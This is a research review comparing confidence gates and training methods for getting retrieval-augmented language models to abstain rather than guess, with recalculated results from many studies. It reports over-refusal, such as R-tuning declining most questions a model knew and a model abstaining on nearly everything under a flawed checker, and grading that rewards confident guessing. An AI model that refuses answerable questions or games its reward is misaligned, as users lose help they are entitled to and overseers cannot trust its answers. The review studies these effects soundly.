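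These results support Baidya's view that training can do more than a gate, but not the view that a gate adds little, because the gate helped even after training. With 300 questions, the margin of error on that gain is about 7 points.

The scores come from two tables, which probably describe the same model. The gate results table doesn't name a model, but Zhou and colleagues compare it directly with the training results table, which is for Qwen2.5 7B. They tested Qwen on Chinese questions, probably from a RAG test set called RGB. The two tables may not cover exactly the same questions, because no whole number out of 300 gives a score of 0.729.

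The gate-only score of 0.523 is less certain than the others. The paper also gives F1 scores for right answers and for refusals, and these two are enough to calculate the overall score. For each F1 score *f*, let

x = f / (2(1 − f))

If *S* is the sum of the two values of *x*, the overall score is S / (1 + S). This formula reproduces the published scores of 0.290 for the untrained model and 0.620 for the trained one. For the gate alone, the F1 scores are 0.240 and 0.590, so the formula gives 0.467, but the published score is 0.523. For the gate and training together, the formula gives 0.720, close to the published 0.729.

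The figures in the gate-only row are also inconsistent. According to the row's other figures, the gate wrongly declined 28.2% of the questions the model knew, and the system answered another 10.4% wrongly. That leaves about 93 right answers, enough for an F1 score of at least 0.47, almost twice the published 0.240. At least one figure in the row must be wrong. The order of the four results would be the same with either score, but at 0.467 the gate alone would do worse than a system that declined everything.

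### How much came from ignoring the passages

The two-stage gate benefited greatly in this test from being able to switch to an answer from memory. The untrained model scored 0.427 without any passages, so removing them would have produced 13.7 of the 23.3 points gained with the gate. If the questions used to set the thresholds also came with only irrelevant passages, the search may have favoured thresholds that make the gate ignore the passages most of the time. Such a gate could do badly when the passages contain the answer.

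A simple threshold, which cannot switch to the model's memory, raised the untrained model's score only to 0.437, lower than the score for declining every question. The gain came from withholding most answers, including those to 77.0% of the questions the model could answer from memory.

The training gain also came mostly from better answers. The published rates allow a reconstruction of what each model did with the 300 questions:

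| | Untrained, no passages | Untrained | R-tuning | Irrelevant-passage training | Relevant-passage training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Irrelevant passages supplied | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Right answers | 120 | 32 | 25 | 100 | 120 |
| Wrong answers | 172 | 159 | 60 | 73 | 180 |
| Declined, model knew | 0 | 54 | 103 | 41 | 0 |
| Declined, model did not know | 8 | 55 | 112 | 86 | 0 |
| **Overall score** | 0.427 | 0.290 | 0.457 | 0.620 | 0.400 |

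Training with irrelevant passages raised the number of questions handled correctly from 87 to 186. The gain of 99 consisted of 68 more correct answers and 31 more proper refusals. Coverage fell slightly, from 63.7% to 57.7%, while the error rate among answers fell from 83% to 42%.

The model also got better at declining the right questions. Before training, it declined 36% of the questions it could answer and 37% of those it couldn't, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether it could answer. After irrelevant-passage training, it declined 27% and 58%. That 31-point gap has a margin of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike the Mistral models that Joren and colleagues fine-tuned, this model learned something about when to abstain. Its training examples closely matched the test, because both contained only irrelevant passages.

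### Training only to answer, then adding a gate

Relevant-passage training provides a useful control. The model never abstained afterwards, but it gave 120 right answers with ten irrelevant passages, as many as the untrained model gave with none. It had apparently learned to cope with irrelevant text without seeing any in training. A gate could then supply the abstentions:

| | No gate | Simple threshold | Two-stage gate |
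|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **No training** | 0.290 | 0.437 | 0.523 |
| **Relevant-passage training (never abstains)** | 0.400 | 0.683 | 0.697 |
| **Irrelevant-passage training (sometimes abstains)** | 0.620 | 0.673 | 0.729 |

The model trained only to answer scored 0.683 with the simple threshold, more than the ungated model trained to abstain. The two systems had similar coverage. The first answered roughly 53% of the questions and got about 37% of those answers wrong, while the second answered 58% and got 42% wrong. When both models used the two-stage gate, the model trained to abstain scored only 3.2 points higher than the one trained to answer, a difference within the margin of error.

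This is probably the paper's most informative result for the dispute over *PassiveQA*. Training mattered a great deal, since neither gate did well on the untrained model. But the training didn't need to include examples of abstention, because a gate could select which answers to withhold once the model gave better answers.

The choice of gate also affected over-refusal. Adding the simple threshold to the model trained with irrelevant passages raised over-refusals from 27.0% to 46.2% of the questions it could answer from memory. The two-stage gate lowered them to 17.6%, presumably by giving answers from memory where the model had declined to answer after reading the passages. The figures for the two-stage gate don't fully agree with its F1 scores, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

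### Why refusals rose with retrieval

The untrained model declined to answer 2.7% of the questions when given no passages and 36.3% when given ten irrelevant ones. Google's sufficient-context study and others reported that retrieval makes models abstain less often. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models started from different abstention rates and received different text.

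Qwen almost never abstained without documents, so its abstention rate could hardly fall. The models in the Google study started from much higher rates. The rise in *DeclineCraft* also began from a low rate, and Thakur and colleagues found it significant in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

The content of the passages also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues replaced one of the ten irrelevant passages with a relevant one, Qwen stopped declining altogether. Xie and colleagues found that search results that seem to support an answer can have the same effect even when they are insufficient. Ten passages that plainly lack the answer may instead signal that no answer is available, especially if the model treats the question as a reading exercise.

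The extra refusals also did little to prevent wrong answers. With ten irrelevant passages, Qwen declined 101 more questions than with none. Its right answers fell by 88, but its wrong answers fell by only 13. On the questions it knew, wrong answers more than doubled, from 33 to 76. The passages therefore made the model less likely to answer and more likely to be misled when it did. A study that measured only the abstention rate would count this as an improvement. Llama 3.1 8B also declined many more of the English questions it knew best when all the passages were irrelevant.

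The reliability of the confidence scores also depended on the passages. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Always giving a confidence of 50% would score 0.25. For the Chinese questions, agreement among samples scored 0.250 without passages, 0.261 with ten irrelevant ones and 0.078 when one of the ten was relevant. Adding ten more irrelevant passages to the set with the relevant one barely changed the score (0.075). The simple threshold therefore relied on an unreliable signal when there was no relevant passage, which is when the system most needed to abstain.

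### The price of training a model to abstain

With ten irrelevant passages, R-tuning raised over-refusal from 35.5% to 67.8% of the questions the model knew. It also increased proper refusals, but the tuned model was poor at choosing which questions to decline. It declined 76% of those it didn't know, only 8 points more than for those it knew, and that gap could be due to chance. Its overall score of 0.457 is again below the score for declining everything.

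R-tuning also damaged the model's knowledge. Without passages, the untrained model gave 120 right answers and the R-tuned model 96. Only 16 of the R-tuned model's refusals were on questions the untrained model knew, so refusals cannot explain the whole loss. Its wrong answers to known questions rose from 33 to 51. The drop in right answers resembles the one in Joren and colleagues' fine-tuning trial.

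Irrelevant-passage training had its largest cost when retrieval worked. With one relevant passage among ten, the untrained model scored 0.863 and the trained model 0.787. The real loss was larger than these scores suggest, because the labels still reflected what the model knew without documents. If the model declined a question it had not known, the test counted this as a proper refusal even though the answer was in front of it. Counting only right answers gives:

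| With one relevant passage among ten | Untrained | R-tuning | Irrelevant-passage training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right answers | 259 | 238 | 193 |
| Wrong answers | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| Declined | 0 | 21 | 69 |

The model with irrelevant-passage training declined 69 questions, but it gave only three fewer wrong answers than the untrained model and 66 fewer right ones. This is probably because its training examples never contained a useful passage, so it learned to decide from memory alone. Models without this training can also decline needlessly. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified the failures of several models that had the right passage, and 24% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model were refusals.

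Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often retrieval fails. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores 0. On 300 questions with only irrelevant passages, training raises the total from −127 to 27. With a relevant passage, it lowers the total from 218 to 155. Training therefore raises the expected total if retrieval fails on more than 29% of questions. If a wrong answer scores −3, the threshold falls to 15%. The calculation assumes that every failure looks like the ten-passage test, and it leaves out adding a gate to the untrained model.

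Zhou and colleagues also tried to avoid this problem by adding examples that contained both relevant and irrelevant passages, with the correct answer as the target. The model then no longer declined any questions when a relevant passage was present. But when all the passages were irrelevant, it declined 18 of the 300 questions, compared with 127 after irrelevant-passage training. As with the other training mixes, examples that taught the model to answer largely cancelled the effect of those that taught it to abstain.

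*Divide-Then-Align* (2025) also divides questions into four groups, by whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it, but it trains on pairs of better and worse replies for each group. Unlike a single target reply, a pair shows the model which tempting reply to avoid. For a question that neither source can answer, "I don't know" would be the better reply.

### A comparison at equal coverage

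The two-by-two comparison gives one score for each system, although the systems decline different numbers of questions. Zhang and colleagues made a stricter comparison in October 2026, but without retrieved documents. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, then set each gate's threshold so that the gated system answered as many questions as the trained model.

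Their version of R-tuning differs from the one above. The model learns to give an answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and the researchers count "unsure" as an abstention. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the results at equal coverage were:

| System | Error among answers |
|---|---:|
| R-tuning | 29.0% |
| Untrained model, semantic-entropy gate | 23.6% |
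| Untrained model, probe gate | 24.8% |
| Model trained for accuracy, semantic-entropy gate | 22.8% |
| Model trained for accuracy, probe gate | 20.9% |

The semantic-entropy gate, which withholds inconsistent answers, beat R-tuning in all nine cases without changing the model. Training the model only to answer correctly, then adding a probe on its hidden states, did even better on average. Relevant-passage training showed the same pattern, with training improving the answers while a gate handled abstention.

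R-tuning is a fairly weak representative of abstention training, however. A newer method that rewards abstention during training had a lower average error than either gate on the untrained model. To find the source of such advantages, Zhang and colleagues count the errors that remain:

errors left = original errors − (errors corrected − right answers broken) − errors withheld

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After training, it answers 70 and declines 30, including 20 that it originally got wrong. Training also corrects a net 5 of the other answers. That leaves 40 − 5 − 20 = 15 errors among 70 answers, or 21%. A gate on the original model that withheld the same 30 answers would leave 20 errors, or 29%. The trained model's lower error rate comes from the corrected answers, since it is no better than the gate at choosing what to decline.

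Developers who use both methods should fit the gate after training the model. Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals less reliable, most noticeably with Llama 3.1 8B. A probe refitted to the trained model's hidden states kept most of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

With retrieval, a gate can also offer a range of coverage levels. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports results for SABER at 19 thresholds. With Qwen2.5 7B, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 lowered coverage from 85.1% to 69.6% and the error rate among answers from 31.1% to 20.0%. About four fifths of the additional answers it withheld were wrong. SABER and the models trained with irrelevant passages were tested on different questions, so these figures can't show whether SABER would do better than those models.

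Zhang and colleagues name retrieval-augmented question answering as a next step for their method. A direct test would apply the same gate to two models, one trained only to answer and one trained to abstain. Both models would receive relevant passages for some questions and only irrelevant passages for others. The test would then compare their errors at each level of coverage, the share of questions answered.

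## Rewarding abstention during training

Supervised refusal tuning shows a model the reply it should have given, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own replies. The model attempts a question several times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns about abstaining depends on the score for "I don't know", which is usually the same as the score for a wrong answer. Changing that score has mostly produced models that make fewer errors, but researchers have rarely compared these models with a good inference-time gate.

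### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The argument covers two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen one can't tell a true date from a false one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

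rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudging whether a statement is valid

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result applies to models whose probabilities match the text they learned from. The paper rejects the view that every language model must hallucinate, because a system that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no such errors.

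Later training could teach the model to abstain, but grading discourages this if abstentions and wrong answers both score zero. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on them, gets 8 right and 32 wrong, and scores 68. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guessing model would score 36 and the abstaining model would still score 60.

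When a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, abstaining is never the best choice, because some answer always has a chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine were graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search fails, a guess based on a related passage still has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The same grading gives no credit for asking the user a question. If a user asked about redundancy pay, a model that first asked how long they had worked would score the same as one that gave a wrong answer.

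They propose that tests state the penalty in the question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This formula is the threshold c/(1 + c) solved for the penalty c. (One of their examples pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Vempala (2025), a co-author, recommended the same kind of scoring in a talk, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

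*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that grading rewards guessing, but holds that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination, which such grading makes worse. The two positions are closer than they look, since a system that is free to abstain can avoid wrong answers no matter how little it knows.

A bigger gap in the argument is that the proof describes the best strategy for a test, and real training may not push models all the way to it. Developers can also penalise errors in training without changing the public tests. Kalai and colleagues answer that a more honest model would then do worse on most of those tests. They acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, and that their theory leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something the user hasn't said. Baidya wants the system to ask the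 user to clarify such questions.

### Eight attempts at one question

Many recent models learn through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of a model's eight attempts are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, the average is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25.

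| Attempt | Advantage if errors earn 0 | Advantage if errors earn −1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answer | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| Abstention | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Wrong answer | −0.25 | −0.75 |

Training with the first reward discourages abstaining exactly as much as errors, while training with the second encourages abstaining on this question. GRPO normally also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the advantages' sizes but not their signs. The values in the last column then become about +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90.

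With a penalty of 1, the second reward gives abstention a positive advantage only when wrong attempts outnumber right ones, which is the 50% threshold again. If four attempts were right and two wrong, the average would be +0.25 and an abstention would have an advantage of −0.25. So as the model learns to answer a question, the reward starts to discourage abstaining on it.

The method can directly reinforce only responses the model already produces, so it cannot directly reinforce abstention if the model abstains in none of its eight attempts.

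### A penalty for wrong answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested this change at Meta and two universities. Their three-level reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-level reward, in which abstentions and errors both earn −1. They trained only on CRAG, a set of questions designed for testing RAG systems, then tested on CRAG and three datasets that they had not used in training. The results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents were:

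| Test set | Untrained: right | Wrong | Two-level reward: right | Wrong | Three-level reward: right | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CRAG | 48.8% | 43.5% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| Natural Questions | 44.9% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 40.5% | 53.7% | 24.9% |
| HotpotQA | 44.6% | 49.0% | 62.9% | 37.0% | 52.3% | 14.9% |
| MuSiQue | 12.5% | 73.0% | 26.1% | 73.7% | 15.0% | 15.9% |

The remaining replies were abstentions. Training with the two-level reward almost eliminated them, as expected from the incentive argument. Training with the three-level reward raised the abstention rate on CRAG questions from 7.7% to 24.0%.

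The gain carried over to the unseen datasets, where the error rate was 26 to 57 percentage points lower than the untrained model's. It was less impressive on MuSiQue, because the model declined 69% of the questions and still got about half of its answers wrong.

The three-level reward increased right answers on all four datasets compared with the untrained model. But compared with the two-level reward, it lowered right answers by an average of 7.8 points and errors by 28.9. For Qwen2.5 7B, the drops were 10.3 and 35.5 points.

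Supervised refusal tuning did much worse than the three-level reward. With Llama and retrieval, R-tuning left an average of 48.8% of replies wrong, against 18.8% for the three-level reward. The R-tuned model also generalized poorly to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and abstained on 91.3% of them. The model trained with the three-level reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

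The advantage was smaller for larger models. On CRAG, errors fell by 24.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama but by only 9.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version, which made fewer errors to begin with.

### How the reward can go wrong

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG. If p is the probability that a model's answer is right, the model should answer when its average reward for doing so, 2p − 1, exceeds its reward for abstaining. This gives the thresholds below. The shares of right answers are calculated from the published scores.

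| Reward for abstaining | Answer if chance of being right exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again reduced errors by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points. A developer can therefore use the reward to choose how cautious the model is, but each setting needs its own training run, whereas a gate's threshold can be changed without retraining.

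The method of checking answers matters as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked the answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. The checker probably rejected many correct answers for their wording, which made abstaining the best-rewarded policy.

A reward that seemed more informative also did no better. Wei and colleagues first sampled 256 answers to each training question, marked the question as unknown if none was right, and then gave a full point for abstaining on unknown questions. Errors on CRAG rose from 19.4% to 21.9%. They attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed during training.

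*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a more generous reward that gives 1 for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for an error. On this reward alone, the safest policy would be to abstain on everything. After training, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It therefore gave about 18 right answers per 100 questions, compared with at most 22 before training.

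### What a gate would have to match

*TruthRL* has no gate among its baselines. Its results do show how selective a gate would need to be, because the model trained with the two-level reward answers almost everything. A gate on that model would have to withhold enough wrong answers, and few enough right ones, to equal the three-level reward at the same coverage:

| Test set | Wrong answers to withhold | Right answers it could lose | Wrong, as a share of those withheld | Wrong, as a share of all answers |
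|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CRAG | 20.1 points | 3.7 points | 84% | 40% |
| Natural Questions | 15.6 points | 5.8 points | 73% | 41% |
| HotpotQA | 22.1 points | 10.6 points | 68% | 37% |
| MuSiQue | 57.8 points | 11.1 points | 84% | 74% |

A gate that withheld answers at random would only reach the shares in the last column. Relative to random withholding, the standard is highest on CRAG and lower on the datasets that the model had not trained on. A gate may be able to meet it, since about four fifths of the additional answers that the SABER gate withheld were wrong, though on different questions. Running a gate on the two-level model would directly test whether the three-level reward teaches better selection than a gate can provide.

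### Training on preferences, with gates as baselines

*Divide-Then-Align* includes gates. Its starting models had already been fine-tuned to answer despite irrelevant passages, and two of the three never abstained. It then trained them on 10,000 pairs of replies using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The pairs were fixed in advance, so the training didn't reward the models for new attempts.

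The pairs also discourage over-refusal, because "I don't know" can be the worse reply when the model's memory or the passages contain the answer. When neither contains it, even the correct answer is ranked below "I don't know", because the model could only have guessed it.

The test had 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The published rates are enough to calculate coverage and error for each system. The consistency gate samples ten answers and withholds them unless more than five agree. The self-assessment gate prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true.

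| Model and system | Coverage | Error among answers | Right, of all questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B, no gate | 100% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| With consistency gate | about 90% | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| With preference training | 64% | 34.5% | 41.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, no gate | 100% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| With self-assessment gate | 70% | 41.5% | 40.7% |
| With preference training | 76% | 34.7% | 49.3% |
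| Llama 3 8B, no gate | 96% | 55.0% | 43.1% |
| With self-assessment gate | 58% | 44.4% | 32.0% |
| With preference training | 68% | 32.8% | 45.7% |

For the last two models, preference training led to more questions answered and a lower error rate than the self-assessment gate. This is evidence for training, although self-assessment is a fairly weak signal and the gated models had not received the extra training.

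The comparison with the consistency gate is less conclusive. The gate withheld only about 300 of the 3,000 answers from Llama 2 7B, and the number of right answers fell by about 24, so at that threshold it was removing mostly wrong answers. A stricter threshold, such as eight matching answers out of ten, would have withheld more, but the paper reports only one setting. The results therefore don't show whether the gate would have matched the trained model at 64% coverage.

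Without DPO on the preference pairs, the 7B model learned only to copy the better replies. It correctly answered 38.8% of the questions that its memory or passages covered, compared with 63.7% with the full method. It abstained correctly more often but refused far too many answerable questions.

Preference training lost more right answers on an unseen dataset. On HotpotQA, the share of the trained 7B model's answers that were wrong fell from 73% to 58%, but its right answers also fell, from 26.7% of all questions to about 18%. When the training data came from HotpotQA, right answers rose to about 31%. The model had learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions, but not to tell which of them it could answer.

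Wei and colleagues also tried DPO. After one round, 43.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies on CRAG were wrong, about the same as without training. Refreshing the preference pairs with new attempts lowered this to 29.5% after three rounds, but it rose to 33.9% after the fourth. With GRPO, which scores new attempts throughout training, 19.4% of replies were wrong.

### GRACE and missing evidence

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reward the model for judging whether the retrieved text is sufficient. They built the training set by running several retrievers on each question. They made sure half of the examples contained the supporting passages, and in the other half they replaced those passages with distracting ones.

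A reply in the correct format earns 0.5 points. The model earns another point if it correctly marks the evidence as sufficient or insufficient. If it correctly marks the evidence as sufficient, it can earn more by quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer.

This reward favours answering. Let *p* be the chance that the evidence is sufficient and *q* the average extra reward for the quotation and answer. Marking the evidence as sufficient earns 0.5 + p(1 + q) on average, and marking it as insufficient earns 0.5 + (1 − p). Marking it as sufficient earns more when *p* is above 1/(2 + q). If *q* is 1, the model should mark the evidence as sufficient whenever *p* is above 1/3.

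Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. A question counted as unanswerable if the search had missed the supporting text. The results for Qwen3 4B were:

| System | QASPER: answerable, right | Unanswerable, handled correctly | HotpotQA: answerable, right | Unanswerable, handled correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained, with three examples | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
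| Supervised training on the same data | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| ARENA, a reward without missing-evidence cases | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

The published score on unanswerable QASPER questions rose from 42.23% to 74.90%, or 82 more questions out of 251. The tradeoff was about 55 fewer right answers to the 1,200 answerable questions. The gain was about as large when keyword search or a reranker supplied the passages. On HotpotQA, the rise of 5.4 points is 11 questions out of 204 and could be due to chance.

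"Handled correctly" here means that the model warns that the evidence is insufficient, though it may then give a best guess from memory. In one published example, it gives this warning and then answers correctly. A company that wants answers only from its documents would still need a gate to remove the guess, but the gate could conveniently use the warning as a signal.

ARENA's results fit the incentive argument. Its reward did not account for missing evidence, and on QASPER the trained model recognised missing evidence about half as often as the untrained one. ARENA also used its own training data, so the reward may not be the only cause.

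Before training, the second model, Llama 3.1 8B, handled 89.2% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions correctly but only 27.4% of the answerable ones, because it refused so often. After training, it handled 44.6% of the unanswerable questions and 88.9% of the answerable ones correctly. GRACE corrected the over-refusal but left the model answering more than half of the unanswerable questions without a warning.

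The gain also did not carry over to another dataset. A model trained on one dataset and tested on the other, probably HotpotQA, handled 59.3% of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for the untrained model. Overall accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 77.8%. Zhao and colleagues call the model robust in this test, but the training did not visibly improve abstention. Their baselines did not include a gate.

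*VisRAG2.0* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar reward to images of document pages. The model records the evidence on each page before it answers, and the reward allows it to record that a page contains nothing relevant. This part of the reward applies only to the model's descriptions of the pages, so that a lucky final answer doesn't reinforce a poor reading of the evidence.

### Search agents that can report finding nothing

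According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers train most leading search agents, the models behind agentic RAG, with a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, an agent that has searched thoroughly and found nothing does best by guessing. The paper adds abstention as a possible outcome, so the agent can end a search by reporting that it doesn't have enough information.

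Zhao and colleagues tested three older search agents on the unanswerable QASPER questions. They gave each agent one set of passages and counted a request for another search as abstaining. Even so, the agents responded correctly to only 18–33% of the questions. All three had 7 billion parameters. Their developers had trained them on general questions, so scientific papers may have been unfamiliar.

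*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) divides the work between a model that searches and a model that answers. The answering model can abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and its abstentions also provide a signal for training the searcher. It was substantially less accurate when forced to answer the questions it had declined, so it was declining the harder ones. It also abstained more appropriately than two earlier search agents, Search-R1 and DART, and was more accurate on the questions it answered. However, the researchers counted those two agents as abstaining when they ran out of searches, which is a weak form of abstention.

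In the main comparison, however, the researchers switched off the model's trained ability to abstain, because the standard tests give no credit for abstaining. This is a small example of the pressure Kalai and colleagues describe.

In a deployed system, the answering model's abstention could instead trigger another search. That would make sense if the first search missed the passage, but it would bring back the risk of over-searching if the collection doesn't contain the answer.

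### Reasoning training and the reason for refusing

Training that improves a model's reasoning can weaken abstention. Across the 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, models fine-tuned for reasoning were on average 24% worse at abstaining than comparable models. The decline appeared even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. Right-or-wrong rewards are a plausible cause, since they are common in this kind of training and nearly eliminated abstention in *TruthRL*. But *AbstentionBench* compares finished models, which can also differ in ways other than their rewards.

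The training may suppress abstention more than it suppresses the model's knowledge that a question can't be answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal recognition that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. A gate could use that information, as it could use the hidden states that Lavi and colleagues studied, but a better reward could also teach the model to act on it. The finding therefore supports both sides of the dispute over *PassiveQA*.

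The rewards described so far are the same whether a model abstains because the passage lacks a date or because it has misunderstood the question. *RefusalBench*, by Muhamed and colleagues, counts a refusal only if the model gives the right reason. In one version, all the leading models they tested had answered the 100 original questions correctly, so a failure on an altered question is probably due to the added defect. Human reviewers approved 93.1% of the altered items in this version and 88.3% in the version with several documents.

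The weak results on that test suggest that a single reward for "I don't know" is too coarse for Baidya's purpose, since whether the model should ask or abstain depends on what is missing. Muhamed and colleagues' method produces questions with known defects, so a developer could also use it for training and reward the model more for identifying the defect than for simply refusing. The developer could add a reward for asking the user a question that would obtain the missing detail.

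### OpenAI's account of GPT-5

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of Kalai and colleagues' argument, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, but still hallucinates. This is consistent with *AbstentionBench*, because a reasoning model can give fewer wrong answers by solving more problems, even if it abstains less often on the ones it can't solve. Comparing GPT-5's right answers, errors and abstentions with those of an earlier model on the same questions would show how much of the improvement came from abstaining.
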